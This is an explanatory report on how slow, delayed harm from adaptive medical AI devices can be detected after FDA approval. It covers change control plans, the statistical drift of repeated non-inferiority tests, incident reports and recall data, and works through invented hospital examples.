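# Detecting slow harm from medical AI that changes after approval

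## How a medical AI system can slowly get worse for patients

Medical AI systems are programs that learn patterns from patients' records, scans or sensor readings and apply them to new patients. Some mark suspicious areas on mammograms, some estimate which hospital patients are about to deteriorate, and some set drug doses. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many of them as medical devices, under rules originally developed for hardware. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged in use.

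That expectation suits a locked model, which gives the same output for the same input until someone releases a new version. It suits an adaptive system much less well, because the system's behaviour changes after approval. This can happen when the maker updates the system, when it retrains itself, when it adjusts to each patient or when somebody alters a model it is built on. Solaiman (2025), in *From Bench to Bedside*, uses "adaptive" more narrowly, for algorithms that learn from the data they process, and points out that these can drift even if the manufacturer changes nothing deliberately.

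Many such changes are improvements, but changes for the worse are hard to detect when they are small, gradual and late to show. If an update crashes the software, staff call the maker that morning, but nobody calls if it delays a warning by two hours for one patient in fifty. The harm from those delays appears months later as a few more deaths among people who were already very ill.

Most AI medical devices have no published baseline for patient outcomes from which to measure a decline. For *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched a trial registry and the medical literature for every AI device on the FDA's list up to December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. This kind of search misses trials that nobody registered or tied to a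 product by name, but it would have to miss hundreds to change the conclusion.

### Four ways a system changes in use

The most familiar kind of change is an update from the maker. Epic, whose electronic records many American hospitals use, supplies a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Decision-Making* (2026) describes outside evaluations showing that the model's performance could fall from one setting to another. In 2022 Epic released a revised version that hospitals could train on their own records. An update like this has a date and a version number, so an analyst can at least compare patients seen before it with those seen after.

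Automatic retraining blurs that distinction. The software refits its model to recent data on a schedule, and no person chooses the new version. Few clinical products do this unattended, but general practitioners in Britain long used a score that was updated in a similar way. The score, QRISK2, estimated a patient's ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke, and its developers refitted it every year to fresh patient records. If that process ran without the developers, a new version could be used on patients before anyone had looked at it, and the data it learned from would already reflect treatment that the old version prompted.

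Some devices adjust to the individual. The Omnipod 5 is an insulin pump that sticks to the skin and works with a glucose sensor. Each time the wearer fits a new pump unit, about every three days, the system recalculates the baseline insulin rate from how much insulin the wearer has recently needed. Dosing therefore varies between wearers and over time, even though everyone has the same program and its version number doesn't change, so comparing software versions would not reveal these differences. The eye and kidney damage from slightly poor glucose control takes years to develop.

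A product can also change when it is built on another company's model. In 2023 Epic began to offer hospitals a tool that drafts replies to patients' messages using GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that Epic accesses through Microsoft's cloud. If a supplier alters or retires the model, the drafts may change even though neither the hospital nor Epic has touched its own software. Regulators are at an early stage in dealing with such products. *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reports that the FDA had authorised no device that uses generative AI as of September 2026. In March the FDA gave a patient-facing application from the company RecovryAI a "breakthrough" designation, which the Congressional Research Service distinguishes from authorisation to sell. In August the FDA issued a discussion paper to seek views on foundation models, the general-purpose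 models on which other companies build, and on how to monitor such products after sale.

### Inputs, accuracy and effect

Hospitals and patients change, as well as the product. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) lists shifts in clinical practice, patient demographics, data inputs, health care infrastructure, user behaviour and workflow, as well as new clinical guidelines. It uses "data drift", "concept drift" and "model drift" more or less interchangeably for these changes. To detect harm, it helps to distinguish gradual drift in a system's inputs, in the accuracy of its outputs, and in its effect on patients. The effect on patients is the difference between what happens to them with the system and what would have happened without it.

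In an invented example, a network of 20 hospitals admits 100,000 patients a year, 5,000 at each hospital. A model uses each patient's vital signs and laboratory results to estimate the risk that they will deteriorate, and alerts a nurse when that risk passes 20%. The maker updates the model every three months, so each version covers 25,000 admissions. Of all patients admitted, 10% die within 90 days, which is 10,000 deaths a year, or 2,500 among the patients admitted under each version.

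Suppose the emergency departments start sending patients with mild pneumonia home. The patients who reach the wards are now sicker on average, so the model's inputs have changed. Its predictions may still be as well calibrated as before, meaning that about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk deteriorate. Nurses answer the alerts as before. The death rate on the wards rises because the mild cases are no longer counted there, but the system helps each patient as much as it did last year.

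If the patient population stays the same but an update doubles the predicted risk of the healthiest patients from 2% to 4%, the system becomes less accurate, and a statistician checking calibration would notice immediately. No patient is affected, though, because 4% is still far below the 20% alert threshold and the alerts don't change.

The more worrying case is when the same kinds of patients arrive and the model predicts as well as before, but patients benefit less because the staff's response has worsened. After a year of false alarms, nurses may respond more slowly, or a manager may have cut the night response team from two doctors to one. The model's measured accuracy may even improve, because timely treatment now prevents fewer of the events it predicts. Such prevented events make correct warnings look like false alarms, a distortion known as confounding by treatment. Software that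 monitors only the inputs would flag the change in pneumonia patients, which did no harm, but would miss the worse response from staff.

These cases are constructed, and in a real hospital several things usually change at once. But they show that measuring one of the three is no substitute for measuring another. The FDA makes part of this point in its request, noting that retrospective tests and static benchmarks, the main evidence for many devices, are not designed to predict behaviour in changing real-world conditions.

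### From an output to a death

A model's prediction affects a patient only indirectly. A clinician decides whether to act on it, the decision leads to treatment or no treatment, and any treatment may or may not change the illness. Each step weakens the connection between the quality of the software and the patient's outcome.

Experience with warning scores on hospital wards shows how weak the link between detecting deterioration and helping patients can be. For years hospitals have scored patients' vital signs and sent rapid response teams to those who score badly. The Korean study *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2026) cites a Cochrane review, a systematic pooling of the research, which found no consistent benefit to patients from the two together. Professional guidelines in the United States still recommend early warning.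 The Korean study attributes the lack of consistent benefit partly to the older scores, which raise too many false alerts and still miss real deterioration, and AI models have outperformed them at detection. That may well be right, but a better model does not give a hospital more staff to respond to alerts. If the response was the main problem, better detection will change little.

The same weakening hides harm. Suppose 2,000 of the 25,000 patients admitted under a new version in the invented network deteriorate, and the new version misses 120 of them (6%) whom the previous version would have caught. Nurses notice half of these patients anyway, but the other 60 get treatment late. If one in five of those 60 dies because of the delay, the update causes 12 deaths in a quarter when 2,500 patients would have died regardless.

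If the next three updates each cause the same harm, there will be about 190 extra deaths a year, and the 90-day death rate will have risen from 10% to 10.2%. Each hospital will have roughly ten extra deaths a year, but its yearly count of 500 commonly varies by about twenty through chance alone. By then the model will be missing 24 more patients in every hundred than it used to. That drop in accuracy should be detectable long before the extra deaths are, provided that someone measures the model's accuracy and can do so reliably.

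Waiting to count deaths is slow. Take the version that the maker releases on 1 January and replaces on 1 April. The first patients admitted under it complete their 90 days that same day in April. The last complete theirs on 29 June, two days before the next version is due to be replaced. Some deaths are known earlier, but nobody can calculate a version's full 90-day death rate while it is still in use. Ninety days is also a short delay by medical standards. If software misses a cancer on a mammogram, the cancer may be found a year or two later, when the woman notices a lump between screenings.

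A doctor looking at a single case won't see much either. A woman of 78 comes in with pneumonia, and her blood pressure falls overnight. The old version of the system would have raised an alert at two o'clock, but the new one doesn't, and a nurse finds her at five. She goes to intensive care, recovers enough to leave for a nursing home, and dies there on day 40. Her death certificate accurately gives pneumonia as the cause. One in ten patients like her would have died anyway, and her notes don't mention the missing alert. The hospital may not learn of her death. There is no broken part to find, as there would be with a faulty infusion pump, so the harm is visible only in the totals, as slightly more deaths in a group where some deaths were expected.

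Dramatic events such as cardiac arrests are too rare at one site to help much in detecting slow harm. The Korean study reported 1.2 to 10 cardiac arrests per 1,000 admissions, or about 6 to 50 a year at a hospital in the network.

### Routes to market, and software outside them

Medical AI devices can reach the American market by three routes. Most use the 510(k), a notification for moderate-risk products. The maker must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technology and tested performance to one already on sale. Products of low or moderate risk with no such predecessor use the De Novo route. High-risk products need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence. A later change to a device generally requires another submission, unless it is covered by a predetermined change control plan, a list of future changes and their tests that the FDA has authorised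 in advance.

The Congressional Research Service put the number of authorised AI devices at about 1,450 in June 2026. By September, the FDA's list had reached 1,614 by Mesko's count, up from 1,451 a year earlier. Most of the difference between the June and September figures probably arises because the FDA updates its list only occasionally. Of the 1,614 devices, 1,230 are in radiology. The 510(k) route accounts for 1,553, De Novo for 40 and premarket approval for 21. About 96% therefore reached the market by comparison with an earlier product, a route that in Mesko's summary requires no new clinical trials. If nobody measured how the earlier product affected patients, showing that a new device is equivalent to it does not provide a baseline for detecting later decline.

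A good deal of clinical software never appears on the list because it is not legally a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took several kinds out of the definition, among them software for hospital administration, for general wellness, for keeping electronic records and for storing or displaying certain data. It also took out decision-support software whose intended purpose meets all four of these conditions, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets at length:

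- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a monitoring system.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, as opposed to a patient, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets that professional review the basis of a recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

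Under this interpretation, a single blood glucose result is medical information, but a stream of readings from a glucose sensor is a pattern, which makes the software a device. One example in the guidance is very close to the invented network. Software that analyses hourly heart rate and blood oxygen to identify deteriorating patients and alert staff is a device, and so is a sepsis alarm.

How closely the FDA oversees clinical software depends largely on how urgent the decision is. The agency reasons that a clinician under time pressure cannot check the software's logic and will rely on it too much, a tendency called automation bias. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's commentary, objects that the agency still bases this concern on one aeronautics paper from 2004. Under the January 2026 guidance, the FDA intends to exercise enforcement discretion over software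 that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, meaning that it does not plan to enforce the device rules. Software that predicts death in hospital from near real-time readings, to guide immediate escalation of care, stays under full oversight.

That division makes sense for fast harm but fits slow harm poorly. Longer-term predictions take longer to prove wrong, and they are also more likely to escape the FDA's attention. A surgeon with enough time can examine the basis for one patient's estimate, but checking estimates one by one will never reveal that the one-year estimates have been two points too low since the spring.

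People also disagree about how to regulate models that hospitals build for themselves. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to write a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He would regulate them, but not as commercial devices. Congress has told the FDA to report on whether it needs new legal powers to oversee how AI devices perform once they are in use.

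## What a pre-approved change plan makes a manufacturer test

Filing a new submission for every significant change is slow for software that can be retrained every month. The FDA therefore proposed the predetermined change control plan (PCCP) in 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

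Under section 515C, a manufacturer does not need a new 510(k) or a premarket approval supplement for a change that is consistent with its authorised plan. The change must keep the device within its intended use, and a device cleared through a 510(k) must stay substantially equivalent to its predecessor. The FDA may set performance requirements for the changes and require the manufacturer to notify people if the device stops working as intended. Congress did not specify a test, margin or comparison.

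Those details are in the FDA's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency published in December 2024 and, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens, reissued on 18 August 2025. The guidance isn't binding, so the comparisons that protect best against slow decline are only recommendations, and a maker can propose a different approach if it satisfies the statute. But once the FDA has authorised a plan, the maker has to follow it, so a weak test that passes review will apply to every update the plan covers.

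### The three parts of a plan

A plan begins with a description of modifications, which lists each intended change and the reason for it. The FDA advises makers to keep the list short and specific. Suitable changes include retraining on new data, supporting a new scanner model, and improving performance in a patient group for which the maker previously had too little data. The maker also states how often it expects to release updates, whether a person or the software will release them, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA is willing to consider automatic retraining and suggests that makers limit how much it can change the software.

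The modification protocol, which is the longest part, covers four subjects:

- **Data management:** where new cases will come from, how the maker will decide each patient's true condition (the "reference standard"), and how it will keep test cases away from the developers.
- **Retraining:** which parts of the model may change, and what triggers the work, such as a certain quantity of new data or a measured drift in inputs.
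- **Performance evaluation:** the measures, statistical tests and pass marks. The FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the last modified version.
- **Update procedure:** how the new version reaches users, what the maker tells them, and what it monitors afterwards.

The plan ends with an impact assessment, in which the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how one change could affect another, and the cumulative effect. The maker writes this assessment before making any of the changes, so it has to predict their cumulative effect.

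### One change from proposal to release

One of the six hypothetical devices in the guidance is close to the alert model in the invented hospital network. This device reads heart, blood pressure and oxygen signals in intensive care and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker's plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms if their rate falls significantly and the device's sensitivity, the share of real episodes it detects, stays within a set margin of the original's. The FDA uses letters in place of figures, so suppose that the original sensitivity is 90% and the margin is one percentage point.

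This is a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of performance at which the new version still counts as no worse than the old. Some margin is unavoidable because no finite test can prove that two versions have exactly equal performance.

A year after authorisation, the maker has enough new recordings to trigger retraining. Clinicians label the episodes of instability. The maker sets aside recordings from several hospitals for testing and retrains the model on the rest. The original version detects 1,800 of the 2,000 episodes in the test set, or 90%. The new version misses 33 of those but detects 27 that the original missed, for a total of 1,794, or 89.7%. The measured loss is 0.3 percentage points. Allowing for chance, with a 5% risk of error, the true loss could be as much as 0.94 points, which is just inside the margin. False alarms have fallen by a fifth, so the update passes.

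The maker then updates the labelling, tells users what changed, documents the change in its quality system and releases the new version. The FDA does not see the results before the release. If the maker later files another submission for the device, it should summarise the changes it made under the plan, but the FDA does not intend to review again whether those changes were adequate.

Releasing this update may well be the right decision. Nurses who hear fewer false alarms may respond faster to real ones, and that could easily outweigh six missed episodes in 2,000. But the test involves no nurses, so the maker is guessing about that benefit.

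If the update had failed, the protocol should have committed the maker to recording the failure and withholding the change. But according to *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025), a commentary on a law firm's blog, the final guidance clarifies that only an "unresolvable" failure blocks a release. If the maker traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan, it can test again. Retesting is reasonable when, say, a batch of recordings was corrupt, but every repeat gives a worse version another chance to pass by luck. A version whose true loss is exactly at the margin has a 5% chance of passing one test and nearly a 10% chance of passing at least one of two independent tests.

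Changes outside the plan need a new submission to the FDA. In one of the agency's scenarios, the retrained monitor can predict instability before it begins. The maker cannot add that claim under the plan, which contains no method for testing predictions. In another scenario, a maker retrains software that recommends ventilator settings as planned but has to test it against a different reference standard, which also requires a new submission. A maker that departs from its plan and releases the change anyway would generally make the device "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and the FDA could seek to seize it or obtain an injunction. Most changes to the plan itself also need a new submission, as Ballard Spahr (2025), another law firm, notes in its summary of the August 2025 version.

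All these rules concern changes the maker chooses to make, so a plan does not apply when a hospital cuts its night response team. A plan is also poorly suited to cases where a supplier alters the language model underneath a product, because the maker may not know in advance what will change. The FDA is still collecting views on how to evaluate and monitor generative devices.

### How many devices have a plan

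Few manufacturers have used pre-approved change plans so far. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, found plans for 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch (2026), reporting on the study in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, writes that the public could see a list of modifications for 90% of the 43, a modification protocol for 83%, a plan for notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. All four were available for 72%. Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity to improve devices and suspect that unidentified barriers are behind it.

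Other counts are hard to reconcile with this one. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) examined 168 devices from 2024 and found plans for 28, or 16.7%. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a preprint with data up to April 2026, found 34 radiology AI devices with plans. The FDA cleared 22 of these in 2025. Together with the 28 from 2024, that makes 50, more than the 43 that Dabek and colleagues found over three years.

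Inconsistencies in the FDA's own records probably explain part of the difference between these counts. For 9 of the 34 radiology devices, the agency's public database did not match the device's summary, and the researchers had to decide between them by hand. The counts also use different denominators. Dabek and colleagues had about 265 devices a year, so the review of 2024 devices, which used a list its researchers accessed in May 2025, may have missed many of them. In every count, a large majority of AI devices have no pre-approved change plan.

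The radiology preprint also scored how completely the public summaries documented each plan. Scores spanned the full scale, from 0 to 8, with a mean of 5. Most of the planned changes involved retraining on new data, compatibility with more equipment or refinement of the algorithm. PCCPs may become more common, because the FDA recently refused a petition to exempt some image-reading software from 510(k) review and, according to the preprint, reaffirmed PCCPs as its preferred way to manage later changes.

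Other countries have similar schemes. Under Japan's IDATEN scheme, in law since 2020, the regulator confirms a plan of changes, and the maker then notifies the regulator of each change instead of applying for a new approval. Canada's guidance on machine learning devices describes a plan with much the same three parts as the American one. Britain's regulator published five guiding principles for such plans with the FDA and Health Canada in 2023, and has planned to include them in a wider reform of British device law. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment do not count as "substantial modifications", which require a new assessment.

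These rules may converge. In August 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, through which national regulators coordinate, published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* describes it as a set of principles for agencies writing their own rules, with a list of what makers' plans should contain. The Japanese practice of notification has an advantage for detecting slow harm because the regulator learns when each version went into use. Anyone who later wants to connect a rise in deaths with an update will need those dates.

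### The ratchet

If a plan allows each new version's sensitivity to be up to one percentage point lower than the previous version's, sensitivity can fall from 90% to 89% with the first update, 88% with the second, and 80% by the tenth, without any update breaking the rule. If the plan instead compares every version with the original, sensitivity can't fall below 89% without breaking the rule, however many updates there are.

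In the invented network, 2,000 patients deteriorate each quarter. A model with 90% sensitivity misses 200 of them, and one with 80% sensitivity misses 400. If, as before, nurses notice half of the additional missed patients anyway, and one in five of the others dies because of the delay, the tenth version causes 20 more deaths a quarter than the original would have. Each update adds only two deaths a quarter to the about 2,500 that would have happened in any case. That increase is too small to detect by counting deaths, so the release test is the best opportunity to catch each drop in sensitivity.

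A full ten-point fall is the worst case. With the test set of 2,000 episodes described above, an update that truly loses one point has only a 5% chance of passing. But if the two versions disagree about as often as they did on that test set, an update that truly loses 0.3 points passes slightly more than half the time, and ten such updates would bring sensitivity down to 87%.

More test data does not solve this problem and can even speed up the decline. An update that truly loses 0.7 points would pass about one time in five with 2,000 test episodes, but about four times in five with 20,000, because a larger test is more likely to show, correctly, that the loss is less than one point. The problem is that each update is compared with the previous version, so the baseline moves.

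Comparing only with the original has its own weakness, which is that it can miss the loss of earlier improvements. Suppose an update raises sensitivity from 90% to 95%. The maker could then release a version with 89% sensitivity, six points worse than the last, and still pass. The FDA recommends comparing each update with both the original and the last version, which would catch that sudden drop but could miss a gradual one. Six updates that each lose a point would take the device from 95% back to 89% without failing either comparison. To prevent this, a plan has to compare each update with the best earlier version too. In an appendix, the FDA asks makers how they will compare performance with "previously validated versions, including the original version", which a careful maker could take to mean all of them.

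Section 515C applies a similar rule to competitors' products. When a company seeks 510(k) clearance by comparing its device with one that has a PCCP, it must use the version that existed before any changes under the plan. A version that has got worse under the plan therefore doesn't become the standard for other devices. But if the first maker later obtains clearance for the updated version in a new submission, competitors can use that version as the comparator. Among devices the FDA authorised in 2024, the comparator was typically about two years old, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025). A decline could therefore pass from product to product, though much more slowly than from update to update.

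### Testing the approval rules

Statisticians already knew this problem from drug trials, where each new drug may be compared with the last one that proved non-inferior. They call the resulting decline "bio-creep". Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated how bio-creep would affect medical software under different rules for approving updates in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They judged the simulated device on its sensitivity and its specificity, which is the share of healthy patients it correctly identifies as healthy. An update was acceptable if it was no more than five points worse on either measure and better on at least one.

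In one simulation, each version the maker proposed was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. Each change met the definition of acceptable on its own, but two in succession left both measures 1.25 points lower. In another simulation, the proposed versions improved for a while, then alternately got worse and better. The table gives the sensitivity of the version in use at the end of each simulation.

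| Rule for approving an update | Steady run of bad trades | Alternating decline and improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version, with a limit on errors | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each update with the last version allowed the decline expected from the arithmetic. This rule approved about nine updates on average, and sensitivity and specificity both fell by around seven points. In the alternating simulation, the same rule did best. Comparing updates with the original did worst of the rules that required any test, because it kept accepting versions that were worse than the ones they replaced. Neither simple rule is safe in general, because a regulator cannot know in advance which pattern a manufacturer's updates will follow.

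The rule in the last row did well in both. It tests a proposed version against each approved version in turn, from the oldest to the newest, and rejects the proposal at the first failure. It also limits the errors that build up over repeated tests. Even with a fixed baseline, if ten unacceptable versions each have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Feng and colleagues therefore set an error budget that keeps the expected number of bad approvals in any 15 rounds at or below 0.2. Each proposal uses some of the budget, and the maker gets it back when the proposal drops out of the 15-round window. In a variant, the maker can earn more of the budget by proving that a version is better than the previous benchmark.

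Strict rules can delay good updates. When the simulated maker simply retrained its model on a growing set of patients, the model's sensitivity ended above 95% under every rule that permitted updates, but it took longer to get there under the stricter rules. Without updates, it stayed at 57%. That gap exaggerates the value of updating, since the first model had learned from only 20 patients, but a locked model can also harm patients by staying worse than it needs to be.

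A more serious limitation is that the error control assumes a stable patient population. In a simulation where the ranking of the versions kept changing, versions that were worse on average sometimes looked better at the time of the test. The strict rule approved some of them, and its average sensitivity was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for never updating. This is likely to happen in practice, since makers often retrain because their patients have changed. A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), addresses how to design rules for shifting data.

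Feng and colleagues also concluded that neither their strict rule nor its variant can control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggested that human experts could do a full review every couple of years, with automatic rules in between. The FDA's guidance does not recommend reviews at fixed intervals.

### Whether a plan can catch delayed harm

Those simulations deal only with accuracy. Feng and colleagues deliberately left out devices that regulators judge by patient outcomes. In five of the FDA's six hypothetical devices, the maker also decides whether to release an update based on accuracy, processing speed or compatibility with new equipment, rather than patient outcomes. A maker needs only stored cases with known answers for such tests and can run them in days.

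The exception is the ventilator software, whose maker validates new recommendations against patient outcomes and adverse events, using pass marks set in advance in the plan. The FDA is therefore open to outcome tests in a plan. These tests are hard to run, however, because stored records show only what happened to patients under the settings clinicians used. Testing new recommendations means trying them on patients in a clinical study before the release. Such a study might be short, since poor ventilator settings can do damage within days. But if the outcome were death within 90 days, the study would take longer than the three months between updates in the invented network.

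For some products, even accuracy can't be tested right away. Feng and colleagues discuss GRAIL's blood test for early cancer, for which the correct answer is whether a doctor diagnoses cancer within 30 months. They add that the correct answer may never be measurable, because the test result will probably change what patients and doctors do.

A plan is therefore most likely to catch delayed harm after the release, through the monitoring it commits the maker to. The draft guidance recommended "real-world monitoring", but the looser final version asks for post-market surveillance plans, which "may include" it. Baumhardt takes the new wording as a sign of a more formal approach, since the international quality standard for devices requires makers to gather information from several sources and evaluate it for trends. That may be right for complaints and reported injuries, but a maker could meet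 the final guidance's expectation without ever measuring how accurate its device is in the hospitals that use it.

The most useful material for detecting slow harm is in the appendix, among the questions for makers to consider. The FDA asks how they will track adverse events for different updates and wrong diagnoses that do not qualify as adverse events, and whether they have criteria for going back to an earlier version. A maker with good answers to all three questions could link a small rise in missed diagnoses to a particular release and withdraw that release. The FDA notes that not every question will apply to every device.

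Outsiders can't easily tell how makers have answered. The preprint *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found no continuous performance monitoring, and no predefined level of drift that would trigger retraining, in the public summaries it examined. The plans themselves may still include them. The FDA recommends that a summary cover the planned changes, the tests, the performance requirements and how users will hear about an update, but it doesn't list monitoring, and makers can withhold trade secrets.

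The public often has no full baseline for judging later versions of a device. Of the 168 devices from 2024 in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, only 49 had a public summary that gave both sensitivity and specificity. A hospital that tested the tenth version of any of the other 119 would have no complete published figures for the first version to compare its results with.

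## What incident reports and recalls can reveal

Few AI devices have a pre-approved change plan, but every device on the American market is subject to some rules after sale. The FDA's reporting regulation dates from 1995 and suits sudden hardware failures, such as a cracked hip implant, which harm one identifiable patient and are hard to miss.

### Duties after sale

American manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, 2025). They normally have 30 days to report, or five working days if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries, but reporting malfunctions is optional. The reports go into a public database,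 MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience).

Makers must also run a quality system under a regulation that has followed the international standard ISO 13485 since February 2026. In RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, the Medical Device Manufacturers Association lists the parts that apply after sale: makers must monitor feedback, handle complaints, control products that don't meet requirements, and use post-market surveillance to make improvements. Makers keep the results in their own files, which the FDA sees mainly during inspections.

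The FDA can also order studies. It can make a study a condition of premarket approval, but very few AI devices reached the market that way. For most of the others, the relevant power is section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which covers moderate- and high-risk devices that meet one of several conditions, such as that a failure would be reasonably likely to have serious consequences for health. The FDA can usually require up to three years of surveillance under this section. This is probably the American power best suited to detecting slow harm, since the agency could require a maker to follow patients for a year and compare outcomes between versions, but the agency has to decide whether to order surveillance separately for each device.

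European law does more to require manufacturers to look for trends. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a deterioration in a device's performance counts as an incident, even if nothing has broken. Manufacturers must report serious incidents individually. For all but the lowest-risk devices, they must also write periodic safety reports, every year for the higher risk classes and at least every two years for the class below. Under Article 88, they must also report any statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of less serious incidents and expected side effects, if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk. The manufacturer chooses the statistical method in advance and specifies the frequency it expects.

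Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to follow a further plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. A device maker can build this into the surveillance it already does. The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to August 2028 at the latest.

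### What the FDA's database contains

Babic and colleagues collected MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023 on a set of 823 AI devices, all cleared through the 510(k) route, and found 943 reports. Two products account for 594 of them, or 63%. One identifies bacteria and other microbes in laboratory cultures, and the other is a home blood glucose meter with a phone app. The other 821 devices account for only 349 reports, so most of them had none.

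The researchers put the concentration even higher, attributing more than 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Their own table doesn't support a figure that high, because the four largest product types in it account for 776 reports, or 82%. By either figure, a few products account for most of the reports, but they aren't necessarily the worst ones. Babic and colleagues suggest that the makers of the two leading products may simply be more diligent about reporting.

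About 91% of the 943 reports describe malfunctions, compared with 77% of reports on devices without AI. About 9% describe injuries. Two describe deaths, both of people who used the glucose meter. A relative told the company about each death, and neither report links the death to the meter.

Incident reports are weak evidence that the devices are safe, because people report a death only when it looks like a device problem. The report categories are also unreliable. In January 2019 a patient had a negative result from HeartFlow's heart analysis, later developed serious chest pain and needed urgent catheterisation. The company found that a human analyst, not the software, had made the mistake, but the database still lists the case as a device injury.

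Many reports also lack basic facts. None of the 943 includes the location of the event, which is also missing from about 90% of all device reports. But 73% of the AI reports don't show whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43% of all device reports, and 32% have no event date, compared with 22%. Missing dates matter most for adaptive systems, because without a date nobody can work out which version was in use. Manufacturers who try to fill these gaps often fail. One glucose meter user refused to help the company troubleshoot, and in another case the user never replied.

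### Recalls

A recall is a stronger signal than a report because someone has decided that the product needs action. Many recalls are corrections, such as a software fix, that leave the product on the market. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised between 1995 and August 2024. Makers had recalled 43 of them, or 4.8%.

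The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days, about 15 months, and a quarter of recalls took almost three years or longer. In the invented hospital network, 15 months is long enough for five updates. The median covers only devices recalled by August 2024. Many of the other devices had not been on sale for long, so later recalls will probably raise the median.

Makers recalled devices without a clinical performance study three times as often as devices with one. The figures in the last column of the table come from the researchers' statistical model, which adjusts for other differences between devices. The figures are for a typical radiology product that combines software and hardware and has no recorded safety problem.

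| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled by August 2024 | Estimated chance of recall within a year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) | 3.7% (1.2% to 12.7%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) | 4.9% (1.6% to 16.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) | 5.4% (1.6% to 19.2%) |

In the model, most of the threefold difference disappears, and the three intervals overlap almost completely. Ren and colleagues conclude that missing information about studies is associated with a higher risk of recall, but they required only an 80% probability to say so. They estimate a 39% higher rate of recall, with an interval from 16% lower to about three and a half times as high. Such wide uncertainty is to be expected with only 43 recalls and more than 30 possible factors. At the extreme, a device with no study information and a European safety notice about how people used it has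 an estimated 53% chance of recall within a year, with an interval from 10% to 99%.

The clearest result is that makers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device, but only 2.1% of software sold on its own. Standalone software may be safer, or its faults may be harder to see. Recall data can't show which is true, because makers recall a product only after someone finds a fault.

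Incident reports gave little warning of the recalls. Ren and colleagues searched MAUDE and the safety notices that makers had issued in 18 European countries. They found nothing in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices, and only 14 had any report in MAUDE. They matched records by product and manufacturer name, so they may have missed some. Still, it seems makers often learn of a fault from their own testing or from customers whose complaints never reach the public databases.

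When reports did exist, problems with how people used the device were among the most common. Makers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with a recorded usage problem. An earlier analysis of MAUDE by Correia and colleagues, which Babic and colleagues cite, also found that user errors and the way clinicians apply AI devices were particularly likely to cause harm. It is encouraging that some reports cover how people use the software as well as the software itself, but they record mistakes that somebody recognised, such as a patient using an expired test strip. When nurses on a ward gradually begin to respond more slowly to alerts, there is no comparable moment at which to file a report.

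### Why reports cannot show a rise in the death rate

In the invented network, a bad update that raised the 90-day death rate from 10% to 10.5% would add 125 deaths to the usual 2,500 in a quarter. Each of the 20 hospitals would have about one more death every two weeks, in addition to the roughly 19 that would have happened anyway.

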